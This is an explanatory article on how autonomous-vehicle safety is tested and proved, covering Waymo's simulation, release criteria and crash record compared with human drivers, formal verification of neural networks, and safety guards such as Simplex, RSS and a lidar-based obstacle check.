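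To check whether simulated sensor data is realistic, engineers can recreate a real scene and compare the detector's output on the recorded and simulated images. The detector should miss the same pedestrians in both. For road users, they can compare the simulated speeds, gaps and reactions with recordings. In Waymo's public Sim Agents Challenge, which ran again in 2025, entrants generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded scene, and the score depends on how well the real movements fit among them. Eight seconds is long enough for a lane change but too short to show a police officer directing traffic at a junction.

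The most demanding check is to predict a release's crash rate and compare it with the actual rate on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this comparison as part of Waymo's process but gives no figures for how accurate the predictions have been.

The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Waymo's injury rate has stayed low as the fleet has grown, so evidently few releases that crash often have passed its testing. Its director of safety research, Trent Victor, told Zipper that every major update goes through real-world testing and "advanced simulations". Waymo still deployed the release whose cars drove past school buses, and its cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the June 2026 remedy. Outsiders can't tell whether the simulator reproduced these scenes badly or never included them.

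Simulation can also share blind spots with the software it tests. Waymo's 2025 post on "demonstrably safe AI" describes one foundation model behind its driving software, its simulator and the critic that evaluates the driving. Sharing a model is efficient, but if that model represents a traffic break incorrectly, the simulator may produce an unrealistic one and the critic may accept the wrong response.

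### Testing the monitor and the stop

A fallback rarely operates in ordinary driving, so ordinary miles say little about it. Engineers have to trigger it themselves.

*Fault injection* means causing a failure on purpose, for example by freezing a camera image, delaying the planner's messages, cutting power to the main computer or disconnecting the network. Engineers then measure how long the car takes to detect the fault, how far it travels and where it ends up. They also need to inject faults at awkward moments, such as halfway through a lane change or just after a first fault.

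If testers make the main computer fail 300 times and the car stops safely every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of such stops fail. If the computer fails once every 100,000 miles on the road, that means at most one bad stop per 10 million miles. Showing the same limit by waiting for real failures would take 30 million miles without a bad stop. The limit holds only if the injected failures resemble real ones, because a computer that sends wrong commands is harder to contain than one that goes silent.

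Staging unexpected events on a closed track tests the car's whole response, from detection to stopping. A team can flood a lane, move cones after the car has seen them, or lay a dummy against the front bumper with one leg raised. The people who tune the software should not know the scenes in advance. Monitoring teams can also replay recorded hazards, but a recording cannot show whether slowing down would have helped.

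To test a monitor on unfamiliar objects, engineers can hold out whole kinds of hazard. They remove every animal from the data used for training and for setting thresholds, test on animals, then repeat this with debris, fallen trees and so on. The precision of the estimated miss rate depends mainly on the number of kinds tested. If a monitor misses two of ten held-out kinds, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, even if the team used thousands of images of each. Once the team adjusts the monitor in response to the results, those kinds are no longer held out.

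Statisticians who study wildlife have a way to estimate what nobody has seen yet. If a survey records n animals, and f₁ species appear exactly once, the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is about

f₁ / n

This is the Good–Turing estimate, and it also works for hazards. Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, and 30 kinds of event appear only once. About 3% of future events will then be of a new kind, which is about one every 330,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet about twelve such events a week. If 15 kinds appear exactly twice, a related formula, f₁²/(2f₂), suggests that at least 30 kinds remain unseen.

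Whether an event counts as new depends on how engineers sort events. A traffic break, in which police deliberately slow the traffic, doesn't count as new if they file it under "slow vehicles". The driving log also leaves out hazards that neither the car nor anyone else noticed, and new kinds of hazard keep appearing as cities and vehicles change.

### How Waymo decides to release software

Waymo combines such evidence in twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues, all at the company, published in May 2025.

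| Criterion | What the review examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and the possible harm |
| Verification and validation | Tests for each requirement, and the risk from any that fail |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
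| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and predicted rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
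| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the power to suspend it |

Waymo compares its collision avoidance with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, which is a harder standard than the average human driver. The discovery rate under "high severity" serves the same purpose as the Good–Turing estimate, because a rate that isn't falling means many dangerous scenarios remain unknown.

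Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's criteria but give no numerical targets for meeting them, and argue that industry and regulators should first agree on the measures. Failing a single criterion does not automatically block a release. The owner of each method writes a report, a steering committee makes a recommendation and a safety board decides. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, but both groups work for Waymo.

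When Waymo approves a software release, it sets a maximum mileage, divides it among cities and extends the release to the fleet in phases. A limited rollout is good at catching software that drives badly in general. If new software caused injury crashes at the rate of human drivers in Waymo's cities, 3.77 per million miles, it would have about a 2% chance of driving a million miles without one. The same million miles could easily fail to reveal a fault that appears only beside a school bus.

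### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo publishes its results for five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
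| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or the human's car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer injury crashes. The largest drop was at intersections, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of an expected 404. Rear-end collisions fell only from 169 to 88. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which someone hit a Waymo from behind.

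Waymo's crash data comes from the reports that American regulators require, and the human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo removes freeways from the benchmark and weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and the reduction to about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction.

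The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all these crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes. The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

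Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crashes instead of using mileage, drawing on reports from every American operator. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, which is evidence, at least for Waymo, against the possible explanation that driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often.

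Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

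### Objections to the comparison

The most substantial objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, with no passenger to injure. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes above a severity threshold caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with someone in the car. Scaling Waymo's injury rate up by the same proportion gives about 1.04 per million miles, which is still about 72% below the benchmark. This adjustment is rough because Jang's sample is older and includes other companies. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, points out that airbags deploy in empty cars too.

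Zipper also quotes researchers who object that Waymo drives mostly on slower streets. That would invalidate a comparison with the national average, but Waymo and IIHS both compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

Sceptics are right that nobody knows how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths. Zipper reports two fatal crashes involving a Waymo in 127 million miles. In one, the Waymo was waiting in a queue at a traffic light when a speeding driver hit the line of cars. One researcher compared Waymo's record with about 80 million miles per death for Americans. The Argument replies that this counts a whole crash against Waymo even when several vehicles were involved. Counted the same way, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about every 56 million miles, against 63.5 million for Waymo. Two crashes are too few for either comparison to mean much. Waymo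 agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and Koopman has estimated that it needs about 2 billion.

The data have weaknesses that a different benchmark would not fix. Waymo combines data from every software version since it began driverless service. Companies write their own crash descriptions, and Jang found that these often omit an airbag deployment or a police response recorded elsewhere in the same report. Waymo also supplies its own mileage, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they publish none. The 82% figure therefore applies only to Waymo on city streets.

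### A good average with a bad habit

California barred Waymo from freeways less than two months after the company published these results. The ban doesn't contradict the results, because the comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. If a car drives between cones past a road crew without hitting anyone, those miles count as crash-free.

Even a comparison that included freeways could miss the problem. Suppose a car meets some rare situation once in 100,000 miles, handles it wrongly one time in five, and injures someone in 1% of those failures. These failures would add 0.02 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's 0.67, and its rate would still be 82% lower than that of human drivers. Yet a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would make the mistake about eight times a week. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take more than 6 billion miles to measure the injury rate precisely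 enough to detect a 3% rise.

All cars running the same software release make the same mistakes, which recur until someone changes the software or keeps the cars away from the situations where they happen. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). California objected to how the cars behave around construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways, and a better average safety record would not by itself resolve that objection.

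*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes two sets of acceptance criteria for this reason, one for overall risk and one for individual scenarios. Checking a scenario criterion requires knowing how many times the cars have encountered that scenario, such as a lane closure. If they passed 300 representative closures in a row without entering one, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1%. Waymo's public data files list crashes and miles, but not lane closures.

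## What can be proved about neural networks and the simpler systems that guard them

Tests check one situation at a time, so a car can pass two tests and still fail in a situation between them. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. Engineers can try to prove properties of the neural network itself, or they can prove only that a simpler system will step in before the network causes a crash.

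### From input ranges to a proof

*Formal verification* of a network starts with a region of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in that region. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof that the property holds or for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. The verifier may run out of time before finding either.

The simplest proofs use interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number could take. Consider a tiny network with two inputs:

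output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

ReLU, a function common in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the output must always be positive.

| | Small region | Large region |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.6 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.6 |
| Output | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.1 |

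The difference is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest. In the small region the output is at least 0.1, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs there. In the large region the output can fall to −0.5, and the property fails at x₁ = x₂ = 0.6, for example.

In bigger networks, intervals often become too wide to prove anything. Suppose one neuron computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), another computes b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2), and the output is a − b. In the small region, a lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and b between 0.4 and 0.8, so interval arithmetic puts the output between −0.2 and 0.6. The true output there is always 0.2 because a and b rise and fall together, but interval arithmetic treats them as if they varied independently.

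Better verifiers therefore keep a formula for each neuron's value in terms of the network's inputs. The formula is exact as long as each ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the region of inputs being checked. If a ReLU's input z can range from −1 to 1, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is (z + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the verifier searches for the slope that gives the tightest bounds on the network's output.

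If the bounds are still too loose, *branch and bound* splits the problem into two cases, z above zero and z below zero. The ReLU is a straight line in each, so the error from that neuron disappears. But splitting 30 neurons this way can produce more than a billion cases. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

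### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same problems and comparable hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that used straight-line bounds without splitting found only 544 proofs. The table gives the winner's results on five sets of problems.

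| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (13,000 weights) | Ten rules linking five numbers about the aircraft to the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a general image classifier (138 million weights) | Same class after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A cut-down YOLO object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the same object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
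| Traffic-sign classifiers (0.9 to 1.8 million weights) | Same sign after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers (under 80,000 weights) | Same class after each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The winner settled every problem for VGG-16 but left more than a third undecided for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Training matters too. The YOLO detector's developers had trained it to resist altered images, which helps explain the 66 proofs. The best of the three traffic-sign classifiers was right on 96% of German test images, but none of the 45 problems for the three classifiers yielded a proof. Those problems were built from only nine photographs.

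Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition's organisers recorded 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the designers of those problems had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers found no wrong answers from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. In the long term, the organisers want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

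Rounding can also determine whether a tool reports a proof or a counterexample. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow this when the output is within 0.0001 of the limit, so a property that matters for safety needs some margin.

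### Why "recognise every pedestrian" is not such a property

To verify that a detector recognises every pedestrian, engineers would need a mathematical description of every grid of pixels that shows one. Nobody has such a description, which is why developers train networks for the task. The rules for ACAS Xu are easier to write because its inputs are a few physical quantities. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York, Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that requirements for perception systems cannot readily be written as provable constraints.

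Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead, meaning that the network gives the same answer for every image close to a particular photograph. If the detector misses the woman with the pram in that photograph, the proof may only show that it also misses her in all the nearby images. The proof does not cover the next photograph, because when she takes half a step, pixels at the edge of her coat change from coat to road, usually by far more than 1/255 of the brightness range. Khlaaf and Ryan add that the size of the region around each photograph is arbitrary and that nobody can list all the images around which the answer should stay the same.

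Making the region larger does not solve this. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a region large enough to contain the night-time version of a daytime image also contains images that no camera could produce. The network may fail on those images, and the verifier would then reject the network for a failure irrelevant to driving.

One way around this is to describe the images with a few meaningful numbers. In another set of competition problems, a generator network draws a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and four more numbers vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The winner proved this for 8 of 21 problems and refuted it for 12. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw, so they don't apply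 to vehicles that it draws badly or never draws.

### Steering between clear air and fog

Ghalan and colleagues applied a similar idea to networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They took a clear and a foggy picture from exactly the same position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier then had to cover one unknown number, s, at each position instead of thousands of separate pixels. The same method covered night and low sun, on a highway and an urban main road. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The car drove at 20 mph with 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. A steering error of about 0.8 degrees would use up that margin in 1.85 seconds, so the verifier checked whether the condition could change the steering by more than that angle, averaged along the route. Splitting the range of s into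 16 pieces tightened the bounds more than a more elaborate algorithm did.

The verifier proved the property for five of the 12 combinations of network, road and condition other than clear weather. In simulation, the car stayed in its lane in all five of these and left it in five of the other seven. In the remaining two, the car drove safely, but the verifier found that the steering could exceed the limit if the strength of the fog or darkness varied from place to place.

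The agreement is encouraging, but the property does not guarantee that the vehicle stays in its lane, because it limits only how much fog changes the network's steering. The network could steer poorly even without fog. One of the five proved combinations used all the spare width, and the same network had already used more than half of it in clear weather.

The results also suggest that a network can satisfy the property and still leave its lane. On the main road, a network trained only on clear images did so on every lap in fog and in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues drove these laps with fog and low sun at full strength, where fog changed the network's average steering by 69% of the limit and low sun by 37%, so the car evidently left its lane while meeting the limit. They attribute the failures to intermediate strengths, the only ones at which the limit was exceeded, but they did not drive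 these laps at those strengths. Averaging the steering along the route may have hidden the errors, because an error to the left at one bend can cancel an error to the right at another.

A blend also represents thinner fog poorly. Contrast falls exponentially as fog thickens, so an object that keeps 4% of its contrast in the full fog would keep 20% in fog half as thick, but it keeps 52% in the halfway blend.

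### Proving the guard instead of the driver

A guard can be much simpler than the software it monitors, because it only has to determine when the car must stop, not how to drive it to its destination. Borg and colleagues discussed a proposal, based on this simplicity, to hold only the safety cage to a high ISO 26262 integrity level. Dividing the requirement this way is justified only if the cage can meet it alone and no single cause can disable both the cage and the software it monitors. SMIRK's cage could not meet a requirement to detect pedestrians, because it can only reject what the detector has found.

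The *Simplex* architecture has a complex, high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple, thoroughly analysed controller, and a switch between them. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) traces several later designs back to it. The switch leaves the complex controller in charge only while the simple one could still keep the car safe. Suppose a car at 40 mph approaches a wall and needs 36 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels up to 1.8 metres between checks, so the simple controller must take over at the first check that finds the wall within about 38 metres. Engineers can then prove that the car will not hit the wall, whatever the complex controller does. The proof assumes that the measured distance is right, the brakes work as specified and the switch acts in time.

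### Keeping a provably safe distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) applies this approach to other traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind", into formulas. For a car at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f, the minimum safe gap is

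d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the most the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a, b and B equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 40.4 metres.

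The proof works by induction. Before any rear-end collision, the gap must first become too short. The rear car then starts braking within ρ and continues until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the formula guarantees that this is early enough to prevent a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short, so it covers a whole journey. The car can also calculate a limit for each vehicle separately and obey the strictest, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

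The proof depends on correct measurements and on the values of b and B. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 metres, and a gap of 40.4 metres can end in a crash. On ice, the rear car may be unable to brake at b. A very high B would protect against almost any braking, but the car would treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, and would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

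RSS is meant to ensure that a car will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed its rules. The car could still be in a crash, since a car surrounded on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original proposal did not state its rules in formal logic, which leaves ambiguities and prevents anyone from deriving their consequences automatically. The rules also concern collisions with other road users, so a car could obey them all and still drive into a flood.

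### Checking everywhere that others could go

A *reachability-based safety filter* calculates everywhere each road user could go, given their position, speed and assumed limits on their movement. It approves a planned movement only if the car could then come to a full stop while avoiding all those places throughout. Otherwise, the car makes the safe stop it has already prepared. This proves that the car will not drive into anyone, as long as nobody exceeds those limits and the filter has data on everyone nearby.

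Cautious limits make such a filter impractical in a city. A car at 25 mph needs about 2.4 seconds to stop. If the limits allow for pedestrians running in any direction at 3 metres per second, each could cover about 7 metres in that time, so the car would have to brake for almost everyone on the pavement. Developers therefore have to assume that people on a pavement will usually stay there, and the proof does not cover a child who runs into the road.

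Another kind of filter takes control when the system reaches the edge of a set of safe states worked out in advance. Engineers have to prove that every state in the set is safe and that the backup controller never lets the system leave it. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights, and Ladner and colleagues report that the winner proved six and refuted six. These proofs cover every state within fixed limits, not just those near one example. But the systems had only two to six variables, while describing the positions and velocities of three road users at a junction takes 12. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) uses a neural network to speed up safety verification, but a filter that relied on such a network would contain a learned component that also needed checking.

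### When the guard cannot see the hazard either

All these proofs assume that the guard has the correct positions of the objects around the car. If the detector misses the woman with the pram, RSS calculates no distance to her and a reachability filter treats her part of the road as empty, so the car hits her even though the proof is correct. This is the main objection to guards, and crash records support it. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and in each one the system had failed to detect an obstacle or had disregarded it.

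A proof can allow for errors in perception. If the gap in the RSS example could be 2 metres shorter than measured and the front car 1 metre per second slower, the safe gap rises from 40.4 to 44.8 metres, and the proof holds again. Extra distance does not help with a pedestrian whom the detector never reports. The limits on the errors also have to come from data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) gets them from conformal prediction, whose guarantees hold only if the calibration data represent later driving. The result is then a probability. If an error exceeds its limit in one frame in 1,000, up to 10% of ten-second manoeuvres at 10 frames a second could contain such a frame. *The missing link* also takes a probabilistic approach, aiming to limit the probability of a crash caused by misperception, assuming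 that everything else works as designed.

Independent sensors can help by detecting objects that another sensor misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want every object to be detectable by at least two independent subsystems. Their target is one death in a billion hours of driving, which nobody could demonstrate by driving, but they argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough. If each subsystem fails dangerously in one hour out of 31,600, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this rate for one subsystem takes about 95,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But if 1% of failures have a cause that affects both subsystems, such as thick fog, both fail together more than 300 times as often as the target allows.

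Bansal and colleagues give the guard its own, much simpler detection method, which uses lidar to check whether something solid is in the way without identifying it. The lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another. On a flat road, each higher beam hits the road farther away, at the same height. When a beam hits an upright surface, the line from the previous point suddenly becomes steep, and the program treats a change in slope of more than 10 degrees as an obstacle. If the driving software has not reported that obstacle and the car could hit it, the guard brakes.

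Because this is geometry, they could prove how tall an object must be for the lidar to detect it at each distance. From that they derived a maximum safe speed:

v = √[(aL)² + 2aD] − aL

D is the distance available for stopping, a is the car's deceleration and L is the delay before it brakes. For an obstacle 75 centimetres high in their simulation, the speed limit was 17.7 metres per second (40 mph) assuming a delay of only 0.01 seconds, and 14.4 metres per second (32 mph) assuming a more cautious half-second. When the researchers removed the obstacle from the main detector's output, a car travelling below its speed limit did as well as one that braked from the start.

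They also tested the lidar method on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, which contain 7,565 sightings of obstacles the car could have hit. An automatic check flagged 163 of these as possible misses. The researchers inspected them by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and found that the method had detected the other ten in several pieces. This is good evidence for clear weather, although the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves and the sightings include the same objects in successive frames.

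The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, not a pedestrian walking into the car's path. It also requires every lidar beam to return from the first solid surface it meets, which can fail in dust or rain and with very dark or transparent objects. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In their simulation, haze would leave 10 metres and lower the safe speed to about 27 mph. Dense fog would leave one metre. The method needs a point on the ground in front of the obstacle, and the nearest beam reaches the ground at 3.9 metres, so no speed would be provably safe. The car also has to detect that the lidar's range has shrunk.

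The proof limits missed obstacles but not false alarms, so a car could satisfy it and still brake for steam or a plastic bag. A guard that looks only for solid objects also can't detect every kind of danger. For example, it could let a car enter a closed freeway lane because the gap between two cones at the entrance is free space.
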